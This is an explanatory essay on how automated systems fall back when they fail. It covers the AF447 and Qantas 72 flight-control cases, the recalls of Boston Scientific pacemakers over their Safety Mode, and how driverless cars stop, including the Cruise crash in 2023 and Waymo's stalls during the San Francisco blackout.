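In April 2023 a French criminal court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found that they had been imprudent, but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris court of appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

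The court's *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus. Airbus had not provided a display message explaining the failure, had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident, had underestimated the seriousness of probe failures and had not kept airlines properly informed. Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had not learned enough from earlier incidents. None of these six faults is the change of control law itself. The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and it rejected the argument that only the pilots were to blame.

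A failure's seriousness rating depends partly on what designers expect of pilots. Airbus had rated the failure "major", which makes sense if crews can reliably cope with it. The court held that a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed regulators to require corrective action and ground the aircraft.

The BEA does not assign blame, and its account is compatible with the verdict. Its sequence of causes includes the pilots' commands and their failure to recognise the stall, while the court considered who was responsible for their poor preparation. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the decision contradicts the prosecutors' submissions, and announces an appeal to France's highest court on points of law. Air France also said it would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

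### A protection that acted on false data

Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data units began sending false readings. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) concludes that the unit was probably labelling one measurement as another, so the flight control computers might, for example, receive an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit did not flag these readings as invalid.

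Two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers had their seat belts unfastened while seated. Twelve people suffered serious injuries. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

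The computers had a filter for false readings. They normally used the average of the first two angle-of-attack sensors and checked both against the third. If either of the first two deviated sharply, they held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. The filter failed if the same sensor spiked again 1.2 seconds after the first spike, just as the holding period ended. For this to happen, the first spike also had to last less than a second, according to an investigation report quoted in a pilots' forum post, *AF447*. If it had lasted longer, the computers would presumably have rejected the sensor.

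If the true angle were 2 degrees and the faulty sensor read 50, for example, the average of the first two sensors would be 26 degrees, far beyond a stall. Taking the middle of the three readings, as the computers do for airspeed, would still give 2 degrees. Airbus later redesigned the angle-of-attack calculation so that false data from any single unit could not affect it, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

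Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests in the early 1990s had all missed the flaw. It caused one known accident in more than 28 million flight hours, or about 36 per billion hours. The ATSB judged that rate acceptable for a "hazardous" failure. The rate would be far too high for a failure that could destroy the aircraft, but the ATSB thought it very unlikely that this failure could have had a worse outcome.

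On Qantas 72, the computers should have switched to alternate law, which would have removed at least the angle-of-attack protection, but they stayed in normal law while acting on false data. Flight 447 is harder to classify. Working stall protection would have made it safer, but nobody knows how normal law would have behaved with three iced probes.

### Mode confusion and surprise

*Mode confusion* occurs when people think a system is in one mode while it is in another. Mistaking normal law for direct law is fairly safe, because the pilots have more protection than they expect. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a pilot who wrongly believes the computers will prevent a stall may hold the stick back.

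Flight 447's pilots may have thought the protection was still active, but the evidence is mixed. One of them said "alternate law" aloud 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, so at least one knew the name of the mode, though not necessarily what it implied. The stick controls pitch in much the same way in alternate law as in normal law, so the pilot could not easily feel that the protection was gone. The BEA offers several other explanations for the continued climb, including stress, distraction and the flying pilot's earlier wish to climb out of the clouds.

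Pilots take much longer to recover from the surprise than to take the controls. Flight 447's co-pilot took over almost immediately, but nobody mentioned the lost speeds until 11 seconds after the disconnection. The earlier incidents suggest that full control can take longer still. When the autothrust disconnects, engine power stays fixed until a pilot adjusts it. Power stayed fixed in ten of the 13 cases, and for more than a minute in five of those. These times don't measure how quickly the pilots reacted, and some pilots may have been content to leave the power alone.

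The BEA explains the delay by distinguishing practised responses from new ones. A pilot who recognises an alarm can carry out a well-rehearsed action without understanding the fault. If the alarm doesn't match anything the pilot expects, they must first rebuild their understanding of the situation, which is slow and diverts attention from flying. Research cited by the BEA also suggests that people under heavy workload favour what they see over what they hear, and may disregard even a loud warning. Adding alarms is therefore unlikely to help much unless they indicate what to do.

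### Who should have control in a crisis

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) propose a way to divide control between people and AI in critical infrastructure, including transport. They argue that AI is likely to struggle in crises unlike those it was designed for, and that humans should be in command when the unexpected happens. In their proposal, the humans in command set the goals, safety limits and escalation rules within which the machine keeps working. Machines handle split-second physical stabilisation, while people approve high-consequence actions beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen also acknowledge that stress impairs human judgement.

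The Qantas crew's response supports giving people this kind of authority. The pilots recognised that the aircraft might pitch down again, diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed safely. The ATSB called their actions timely and appropriate. However, human approval could not have prevented the first pitch-down, because the command lasted less than two seconds. Sharma and Pursiainen assign this kind of rapid stabilisation to machines, provided that engineers have assured its safety. Airbus's engineers had tried to assure the safety of their system but missed the flaw.

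The proposal does not cover what was needed on Flight 447, where someone had to keep the aircraft steady for about a minute while the crew worked out what had happened. That is too long to count as split-second stabilisation and too short for setting goals and limits. Sharma and Pursiainen say that highly autonomous systems must be capable of "timely control transfer". The A330 transferred control at once, but the pilots did not understand the situation in time, so a useful test of timeliness has to include how long people need to understand what they are taking over.

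One answer is for the flight computer to fly the aircraft through that minute. After losing its speed readings, it could keep the wings level and hold a safe pitch and engine power, much as the written procedure tells pilots to do, until the pilots were ready to take over. The computer would not need airspeed for this, because separate inertial sensors measure the aircraft's attitude. The BEA's simulation suggests that flight 447 needed little correction apart from roll.

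Such a mode would still depend on sensors. The faulty unit on Qantas 72 produced wrong attitude data as well as wrong angles of attack, although it flagged the attitude data as invalid. The computer would need to compare several inertial units and hand control to the pilots if the units disagreed. Some sudden handovers would remain, but far fewer than with a design that hands over whenever the airspeed probes ice up.

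## A pacemaker's Safety Mode that can withhold pacing

Some pacemakers contain a second, simpler circuit that paces the heart if the main computer fails, because nobody can take over the way pilots can when an airliner's computers withdraw their protections. Boston Scientific, a US manufacturer, calls this fallback Safety Mode. It uses the same settings for every patient, and a pacemaker that enters it stays there until a surgeon replaces the device. For most patients, the main harm is an early operation. But in some people who depend on their pacemaker for nearly every heartbeat, Safety Mode can stop pacing for seconds at a time.

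### What a pacemaker senses and paces

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, and two lower ones, the ventricles, which pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. Normally an electrical signal makes the atria contract first and the ventricles a fraction of a second later. A pacemaker helps when this signal is too slow or does not get through. Its metal case holds the battery and electronics and sits under the skin of the upper chest. Insulated wires called *leads* run from the case into the heart. The leads pick up the small voltage heart muscle produces when it contracts and deliver pulses that make the muscle contract.

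The simplest common pacing mode uses one timer, which restarts at every heartbeat. If the pacemaker senses a natural beat in a ventricle before the timer runs out, it sends no pulse. Otherwise, it paces the ventricle. Doctors call this mode VVI because it paces the ventricle, senses the ventricle and inhibits the pulse when a natural beat occurs.

Most models in Boston Scientific's Accolade family do more than this. Dual-chamber models pace an atrium and a ventricle in sequence. Cardiac resynchronization therapy pacemakers (CRT-Ps) coordinate the two ventricles in patients with heart failure.

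Some patients need only an occasional pulse. Others are *pacemaker-dependent*, meaning that without pacing their heart beats too slowly to keep them conscious or does not beat at all.

### How a weak battery triggers Safety Mode

In a guide for clinicians, Boston Scientific (2026) describes Safety Mode as a backup for faults in the pacemaker's processor, program code or memory. It runs on separate hardware with as few parts as possible, so it can work when the processor has failed. The pacemaker enters Safety Mode when its main computer resets three times within about 48 hours.

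In the Accolade family, many of these resets came from the battery. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) traces the problem to the way some workers had processed battery cathodes before September 2018. Their technique left a higher concentration of lithium salts, which could mean too little electrolyte between the battery's electrodes. This raises the battery's impedance, which acts like a resistance inside the battery. The electronics then receive

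battery voltage − current × internal resistance

In a hypothetical example, a battery produces 3 V, and the pacemaker's computer resets if it receives less than 2 V. Pacing draws 0.01 milliamps, while telemetry, the radio link to a doctor's equipment, draws 5 milliamps. If the battery's internal resistance is 100 ohms, telemetry lowers the voltage to 2.5 V and the computer keeps running. At 300 ohms, telemetry lowers it to 1.5 V and the computer resets. Pacing still lowers the voltage by only 0.003 V, so the battery appears healthy until the device performs a task that draws much more current.

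The reset interrupts the demanding task and the voltage recovers. If a clinician tries telemetry again, the computer may reset again, and the third reset puts the pacemaker in Safety Mode permanently. Boston Scientific found that devices became susceptible when they had about four years of battery life left. About 70% of the events occurred while a clinician was checking the pacemaker, so the check often triggered Safety Mode. The rest happened in daily life, when the device turned on its radio or tested its memory.

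The designers intended Safety Mode for a failed computer, but a weak battery triggered it while the computer still worked. The main computer could probably have continued pacing, with settings chosen for the patient, if it had stopped using the radio, which would make the change to Safety Mode a false switch.

### The fixed settings

Clinicians cannot adjust how Safety Mode paces. The table compares its settings with the factory settings of an ordinary pacemaker.

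| Setting | Safety Mode | Factory setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum heart rate | 72.5 beats per minute | 60 (45 for CRT-Ps) |
| Pulse | 5.0 V for 1.0 ms | 3.5 V for 0.4 ms |
| Smallest signal that counts as a heartbeat | 0.25 mV | 2.5 mV |
| Response to a magnet | None | Usually fixed-rate pacing |

Boston Scientific's guide lists risks for most of these settings but rarely explains why they were chosen. The rate of 72.5 beats a minute presumably gives most people enough blood flow at rest. Clinicians cannot program this rate, so it may also help them recognise Safety Mode on a heart trace. But Safety Mode paces only the ventricles. If a patient's atria naturally beat more slowly than this rate, the atria and ventricles may beat out of sync, which can bring on symptoms of heart failure.

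A strong, long pulse is more likely to make the heart contract, whatever the state of the lead and the tissue around it. It also uses more energy. With the same lead, the energy in a pulse is proportional to the square of the voltage times the duration, so a Safety Mode pulse uses

(5.0² × 1.0)/(3.5² × 0.4) ≈ 5.1

times as much as a pulse at the factory setting. The higher rate raises this to about six times as much per minute for a patient who needs constant pacing. Pacemakers normally keep enough charge in reserve for three months after they signal that they need replacing. Boston Scientific warns that the reserve may not last that long in Safety Mode, so a fallback that a weak battery can trigger also drains the battery faster.

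High sensitivity reduces the risk of missing a natural heartbeat and pacing on top of it, which can occasionally start a dangerous rhythm. Boston Scientific's implantable defibrillators use the same 0.25 mV limit in Safety Mode. They have to detect the weak, chaotic signals of a heart in fibrillation, so high sensitivity is probably more useful in them than in a pacemaker.

A *bipolar* lead has two electrodes close together near its tip, while a *unipolar* lead has one and uses the pacemaker's case as the other. Safety Mode is unipolar because, according to the company's guide, a bipolar lead is not always present. Unipolar pacing works with both kinds of lead, but bipolar pacing through a unipolar lead would deliver nothing because the circuit would be incomplete.

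This is a good reason for unipolar pacing, but a serious drawback of unipolar sensing is that its widely spaced electrodes also pick up signals from other muscles, including those in the chest. *A Fortuitous Syncope. The pitfalls of Integrated Bipolar Defibrillator Leads* (Salukhe, Wright and colleagues, 2008) gives the distance between the electrodes as about 100–150 mm for unipolar sensing and at most about 8 mm for a dedicated bipolar lead.

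### How muscle signals stop the pacing

At 72.5 beats per minute, the timer runs for about 828 ms (60,000/72.5). The circuit ignores signals for 250 ms after it paces. After that, any signal above the sensitivity limit, even one from a chest muscle, counts as a heartbeat and restarts the timer.

Suppose a pacemaker-dependent patient pushes a heavy door, and the circuit picks up a muscle signal every 600 ms for six seconds. Each signal arrives before the 828 ms are up, so the circuit sends no pulse until 828 ms after the last signal, 6.8 seconds after the previous pulse. A patient whose own heart rhythm is adequate might notice nothing, but a dependent patient's heart could stop beating for the whole interval, which is long enough to cause fainting.

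Safety Mode has some protection against this. If the circuit classifies a signal as electrical noise, the pacemaker ignores what it senses and paces at a fixed rate. This presumably works best against rapid, continuous interference. Muscle signals spaced like heartbeats can still cause the pacemaker to withhold pacing.

The usual emergency remedy is to hold a magnet over the pacemaker, which normally makes it pace at a fixed rate, but the magnet has no effect in Safety Mode.

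Surgery to replace the device can also interrupt pacing. Surgeons often use electrocautery, which cuts and seals tissue with an electric current, and the sensitive circuit may register that current as heartbeats and withhold pacing. Unipolar pacing also works only while the case touches the body, so pacing can stop when the surgeon lifts the case out. Boston Scientific tells surgeons to expect both problems.

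Safety Mode's settings suit a patient who has some natural heart rhythm and needs pacing as a backup, but they can be dangerous for one who depends on the pacemaker. To look for patients at risk, doctors can ask them to tense their arms and chest while watching the heart trace, but Boston Scientific says such tests do not reliably predict whose pacing will be withheld in Safety Mode.

### The first recalls

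Boston Scientific first warned about battery impedance in June 2021, in an earlier pacemaker family, Ingenio. The company expected at least a third of the affected devices to enter Safety Mode before their batteries ran down normally. It put the lifetime risk of life-threatening harm from lost pacing at less than 1 in 15,000, according to its *Rhythm Management Product Performance Report* (2026).

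By late 2023 that estimate looked far too low. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Update to 2021 Advisory Regarding Certain Boston Scientific Pacemakers* (2023) reports that Safety Mode occurred in 8% of devices by nine years after implantation, 12% by ten years and 49% by eleven. If doctors did not replace the devices at the recommended time, the risk of life-threatening harm at eleven years was 1 in 769, about 20 times the earlier upper estimate. The fault appears late in a battery's life, so data from younger devices had shown little of it.

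Even the 1 in 769 figure averages over patients with very different risks. If, for example, a quarter of patients were pacemaker-dependent and only they could suffer this harm, their risk would be about 1 in 192.

The 2023 update also described a different way to lose pacing. In 15 reports, pacing paused, in some cases for about 20 seconds, while an older device was changing to Safety Mode during telemetry. The slow transition caused these pauses, which did not require any muscle signals. Three pacemaker-dependent patients had died, all with devices already within the company's recommended replacement period.

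The Accolade recall followed in December 2024 and covered about 203,000 devices, or 13% of the family. The company had confirmed 697 malfunctions among them. By nine years, the fault had occurred in 2.0% of the CRT-Ps, 0.6% of dual-chamber pacemakers with standard batteries and 0.4% of those with extended-life batteries. The rate in the rest of the family was about 0.1%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class.

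Doctors had to weigh the risk of Safety Mode against the risk of an operation to replace the device. Boston Scientific advised early replacement only for patients whom Safety Mode could harm, and only once the device had four years or less of battery life left. It also suggested that clinics have these patients lie down during checks and keep resuscitation equipment nearby.

### A repair that added false switches

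In August 2025 the company released SMR5, a software update that gave the Accolade family a much milder fallback for a weak battery. The software regularly tests the battery's impedance and alerts the clinic if it is rising. If the impedance keeps rising, the software turns off wireless telemetry before the radio can cause resets. The pacemaker continues to pace with the patient's own settings, but it can no longer send data from home and needs replacing earlier than planned.

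Within weeks, the company warned of two faults in the update, which the FDA's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) describes. First, the software did not turn off every kind of wireless telemetry, so some devices could still enter Safety Mode. Second, if a magnet was near the pacemaker during the daily battery test, the software could misread the result and turn off wireless telemetry even though the battery was fine.

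The remote monitoring system could then show an absurd message, for example that the pacemaker had been due for replacement since 1 January 2000. It also displayed an instruction for clinicians to contact the company, which should have made needless operations less likely.

These false switches did not affect pacing, so they were much less dangerous than an unnecessary switch to Safety Mode. But patients lost remote monitoring, which can reveal other problems between clinic visits. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, described the loss of wireless telemetry as permanent.

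It turned out to be reversible. In March 2026 the company released another update, SMR6, which corrected both faults and a third that could have frozen the battery reading but that nobody had reported in a patient. Another letter from the company, *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), explains how to restore monitoring after a false alarm caused by a magnet. A clinic installs SMR6 in the pacemaker and gives the patient a new communicator, which relays data from home.

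According to the main letter, Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026), 7.6% of CRT-Ps and extended-life dual-chamber pacemakers with the new battery test will need early replacement because high impedance causes the software to turn off wireless telemetry. These devices lose an average of 10.9% of their expected life. The company therefore extended the recall to all Accolade devices of these two types.

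This 7.6% is well above the 2.0% and 0.4% of recalled devices that had entered Safety Mode by nine years. The figures cover different groups and periods, so the gap does not measure the rate of false switches. However, the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* says that the earlier alert may also flag some devices that were not at risk of entering Safety Mode in daily life. Boston Scientific offers individual follow-up advice to prevent unnecessary replacements and is developing another update to improve the test.

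For pacemaker-dependent patients, replacing some devices too early is better than letting others enter Safety Mode without warning. The battery test gives the clinic time to plan the replacement and keeps the patient on suitable settings until then. Boston Scientific says the test prevents battery-related Safety Mode outside clinics. A risk remains in clinics, where a clinician can still cause resets by holding a telemetry wand over the chest. This risk applies to dependent patients who have no remote monitoring and whose CRT-P or extended-life pacemaker has three years or less of battery life left.

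### What the injury reports show

According to the FDA, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the Accolade problem by 18 March 2026. The FDA's notice on the 2024 action, *Pacemaker Recall*, had listed two deaths and 832 injuries.

A large share of the 2,557 reported serious injuries may be operations to replace the pacemaker. US reporting rules define a serious injury as one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage, so a replacement operation can count even if the patient never fainted. The FDA does not break the total down, but Boston Scientific says that early replacement has been the most common outcome. Some of the increase since 2024 may come from doctors looking for the problem after the recall.

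Of the four patients who died, three had fainted and gone to hospital after battery impedance put their pacemakers into Safety Mode. The fourth died after the replacement operation. The company's report does not establish how much Safety Mode contributed to each death.

Comparing Safety Mode with other manufacturers' emergency modes could show whether this much harm is normal. The conference abstract *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients* (Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the backup mode in Abbott's pacemakers and the reset mode in Medtronic's, using reports from 2014 to 2024 in the FDA's database of device problems. Major events included fainting, cardiac arrest, heart failure and falls.

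| Reported events | Boston Scientific | Abbott | Medtronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major events | 537 | 80 | 31 |
| Share of all major events | 82.9% | 12.3% | 4.8% |

The number of reports depends on how many devices are in use, how often they enter the emergency mode, how much harm the mode does and how often people report that harm. The table therefore does not show that Safety Mode is nearly seven times as dangerous as Abbott's mode. Boston Scientific's battery problem sent many pacemakers into Safety Mode, so the company would probably have had more reports even if its mode were no worse than the others. Doctors report voluntarily and may report more after a well-publicised recall. Boston Scientific says it does not know how many malfunctions go unreported.

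The descriptions in the fainting reports are better evidence. Of the 354 reports of fainting in Safety Mode, 204 described pacing that stopped or a circuit that picked up the wrong signals. None of the 71 reports for the other two modes did. If the true proportions were equal, a difference this large would be practically impossible by chance, and it does not depend on the number of devices in use. Doctors may have described the problem more often because Boston Scientific had warned them about it, which could still explain part of the difference.

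There is weaker evidence that the faints themselves were more harmful in Safety Mode. Head injuries followed 24 of the 354 faints in Safety Mode (6.8%) and two of the 71 in the other modes (2.8%). One or two more reports of head injury in the smaller group would change that comparison considerably.

Bahbah and colleagues conclude that most of the harm appears to come from Safety Mode's high sensitivity and that the mode may be unsafe for pacemaker-dependent patients. The way Safety Mode works supports this. They found that high battery impedance was the most common cause of Safety Mode but not the only one, so fixing the battery problem does not remove the danger from the mode's settings.

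### Whether Safety Mode should be permanent

A permanent latch makes sense for the fault the designers had in mind, a failing memory or processor. A pacemaker with that fault could leave a patient with no pacing if it returned to normal mode. Three resets in two days are a reasonable sign of such a failure, and a simple backup circuit is safer than a computer that keeps crashing.

The argument is much weaker when the cause is a brief drop in voltage. The device resets because its voltage has fallen below a limit, so in principle it could record that cause and respond differently. SMR5 and SMR6 do something similar by acting on battery impedance before the resets begin.

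The latch also makes each false switch unusually serious, because a patient in Safety Mode needs an operation, whereas controllers can restart a spacecraft by radio and a householder can reset a circuit breaker by hand. Some pacemakers have fallbacks that are easier to undo. *In Vitro Assessment of 3T MRI Effects*, a laboratory study, describes five older pacemakers that returned to default settings after exposure to a magnetic resonance scanner. The researchers could reprogram all five.

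Reversing a switch helps little if its cause remains. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* describes patients whose pacemakers had changed from bipolar to unipolar sensing through a separate "safety switch". Clinicians at first reversed this change, but in five patients the switch recurred on the same lead. Two patients had significant pauses because the unipolar circuit picked up noise from the lead. Clinicians could not reliably keep their devices in bipolar mode, and both patients needed early surgery.

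An Accolade pacemaker with a bad battery could similarly return to Safety Mode at the next telemetry session. A latch that only a clinician could release would still be better than a permanent one, if the clinician could also turn off the radio. The patient would get their own settings back and could wait for a planned operation.

This would not protect patients until someone knew about the switch. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), only a clinic visit or remote monitoring can reveal that one of these pacemakers is in Safety Mode. Boston Scientific's defibrillators, by contrast, beep every six hours. Without remote monitoring, a patient's pacemaker could stay in Safety Mode for months, so the mode's settings need to be safe even if nobody intervenes.

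Constant fixed-rate pacing would prevent muscle signals from stopping the pulses, but it would compete with the natural rhythm of patients who have one. It might be better for the clinic to store a few details in the backup circuit at implantation, such as whether the patient depends on pacing and has a bipolar lead. This would make the backup slightly more complicated, and a wrong entry could be dangerous. Keeping the magnet response would be simpler, and would let a paramedic start fixed-rate pacing within seconds by placing a magnet on the patient's chest.

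## Driverless cars that stop when they are unsure

Unlike a pacemaker, a driverless car in trouble can stop. Stopping prevents most of the harm it could do by driving on, but a stationary car can still cause a crash or block an ambulance, and the car may hurt someone on its way to a stopping place. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, moved after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. Cars run by Waymo, Google's sister company, wrongly remained stopped at dark traffic lights in the same city in December 2025.

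### The minimal risk condition

The *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that a driverless car is designed to reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a document by the engineering standards body SAE International that sorts automated driving into levels. At Level 3, the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition without a driver's help, but only within its *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds and weather its maker designed it for. According to Stanford CIS (2022), the condition covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

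The right place to stop depends on the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with damage to its forward lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances ahead, might stop immediately.

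Despite its name, SAE's definition of a "minimal risk condition" doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is small. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for years that SAE should set a minimum standard for it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not. Such a car still depends on a person to get it out of trouble, even if that person is miles away.

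### Three ways to stop

A car can stop in its lane, pull over or drive on to a safer place. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and an in-lane stop. In a straight stop the car only brakes, while in an in-lane stop it also steers to follow its lane.

Stopping in lane is the easiest response for the car, but it requires the most from the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at 30 m/s (108 km/h) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 m to stop, by the same calculation as for the car with a safety monitor. This is easy on a straight, clear road, but if a bend hides the stopped car until it is 100 m away, the driver hits it at about 19 m/s. At a city speed of 10 m/s, the same driver needs only 25 m, so an in-lane stop is much safer on a city street than on a motorway.

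Pulling over removes most of this danger, but the car has to find a space and detect what is beside it. Driving on to an exit or a car park requires nearly all of the car's systems to work. A car with a serious fault therefore has the fewest ways to stop, and may have to stop where it is most exposed.

### What the UN and Chinese rules require

The main international text is the UN's draft Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. It is not yet in force, but will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of the 30 July notice (United Nations, 2026). It would require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring its performance on the road (UN News, 2026).

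The regulation uses the term *mitigated risk condition*. It sets out when a car must reach one, but not how or where, according to a summary of proposed guidance, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. Acceptable outcomes include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

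That freedom is sensible because the right choice depends so much on the fault, but it leaves a gap in reporting. Manufacturers have to report a car that fails to reach the condition when it needs to. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to the UN working group, notes that they need not report a car that reaches it in an "unsafe place", a term the regulation does not define. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that stopped across the exit of a fire station.

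Two other provisions narrow the gap somewhat. The draft regulation prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic, and a British proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs clarifies that ordinary behaviour, such as waiting to make an unprotected turn, is allowed. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes guidance that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim to stop somewhere safe and obey traffic rules on the way.

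Some automated cars fall back on a person in the driver's seat, who faces the same problem as a pilot when an autopilot disconnects. The UN group is working on this problem. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland and other countries proposed that the car should gradually reduce its own control as the person takes over. The car could take control back if the driving became unsafe, and it would stop if the person was not ready in time, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

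China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*. If a Level 3 car's user does not take over, the car must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. An earlier draft, described in Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), referred to moving the car to a place where it does not hinder traffic.

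A Level 4 car must manage risks by itself, without relying on remote assistance for the driving task, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), which described the standard six weeks before its publication. This might rule out a car that waits for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, depending on what counts as driving. Such a car still does all the steering and braking, but it does not move until the worker answers. TechNode reports that the final text also has requirements for remote assistance.

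### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco street and threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but ran the pedestrian over. It stopped, then drove about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the car had pulled over after the collision, and Cruise published the technical report in January 2024. Depending on the type of crash, the software could keep the car where it was, pull it over or send it on to a safer place. Exponent found that the software had detected the impact but misclassified it as a collision with the side of the car, for which the design called for pulling over.

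One of the car's side cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because it detected its wheels turning unevenly and treated this as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over is often the better choice after a minor bump, because it clears the lane and reduces the risk of a second crash. But the car needed a correct diagnosis to choose it safely, and the crash had made the diagnosis difficult. Suppose, for illustration, that staying in the lane causes 1 unit of harm through delay and collision risk, while dragging someone causes 1,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is less than about 0.1%. Software can rarely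 establish that when the car has just hit something it cannot identify, so the car should stay put until there is better evidence, for example from a sensor or a person looking underneath.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after crashes like this one. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

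### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's robotaxi services, asked Waymo to explain why its cars had stopped in traffic. In its reply, Waymo (2026) says 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

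A Waymo car treats a traffic light that is out as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns to cross. Sometimes it first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it stays in a fallback mode until it gets a reply, which normally comes quickly. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days on the road, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

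This worked for several hours. Some signals were out by noon, and Waymo noticed no particular difficulty. At about 3 pm it began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above usual and replies slowed. Some cars remained stationary at dark junctions, adding to the congestion on already disordered streets. Waymo does not explain the timing, but the sun had just set and traffic may have been getting worse. At about 5:55 pm it suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

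Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area during those 11 hours. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, someone had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars. At most 829 cars were involved, so they averaged about two stops each.

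The filing gives several reasons not to blame all 1,593 stops on dark signals. Some were due to heavy traffic, erratic drivers or routine events such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. The commission's definition covers stops in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it is not always possible to tell whether help was necessary without reviewing each stop. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

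These caveats are reasonable, but the 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it does not measure how long the cars stood there. The stops would total 53 hours if they averaged two minutes each, and 265 hours if they averaged ten. Waymo has not published the durations, and at a hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to tell city supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

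### What the city recorded

The most serious evidence comes from the city's emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, describes three cases in which a Waymo car got in the way of the fire department.

The first incident came at about 2:20 pm, when firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other crews. This was well before the surge in requests, so the backlog at 5 pm does not explain it.

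At 5:14 pm a dispatcher sent an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo car blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers at 5:28 and were still asking for an arrival time at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit got there in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked the street for another unit. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53.

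Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed hotline answers. The hotline had performed badly before. One afternoon in June 2025, five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

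Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking buses or trams, one of them for 41 minutes. Overall, the city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The comparison is rough, because a blackout changes the traffic and may make people more likely to complain. SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot use its records to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks many incidents went unrecorded because staff were too busy to write them down. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city found at least four.

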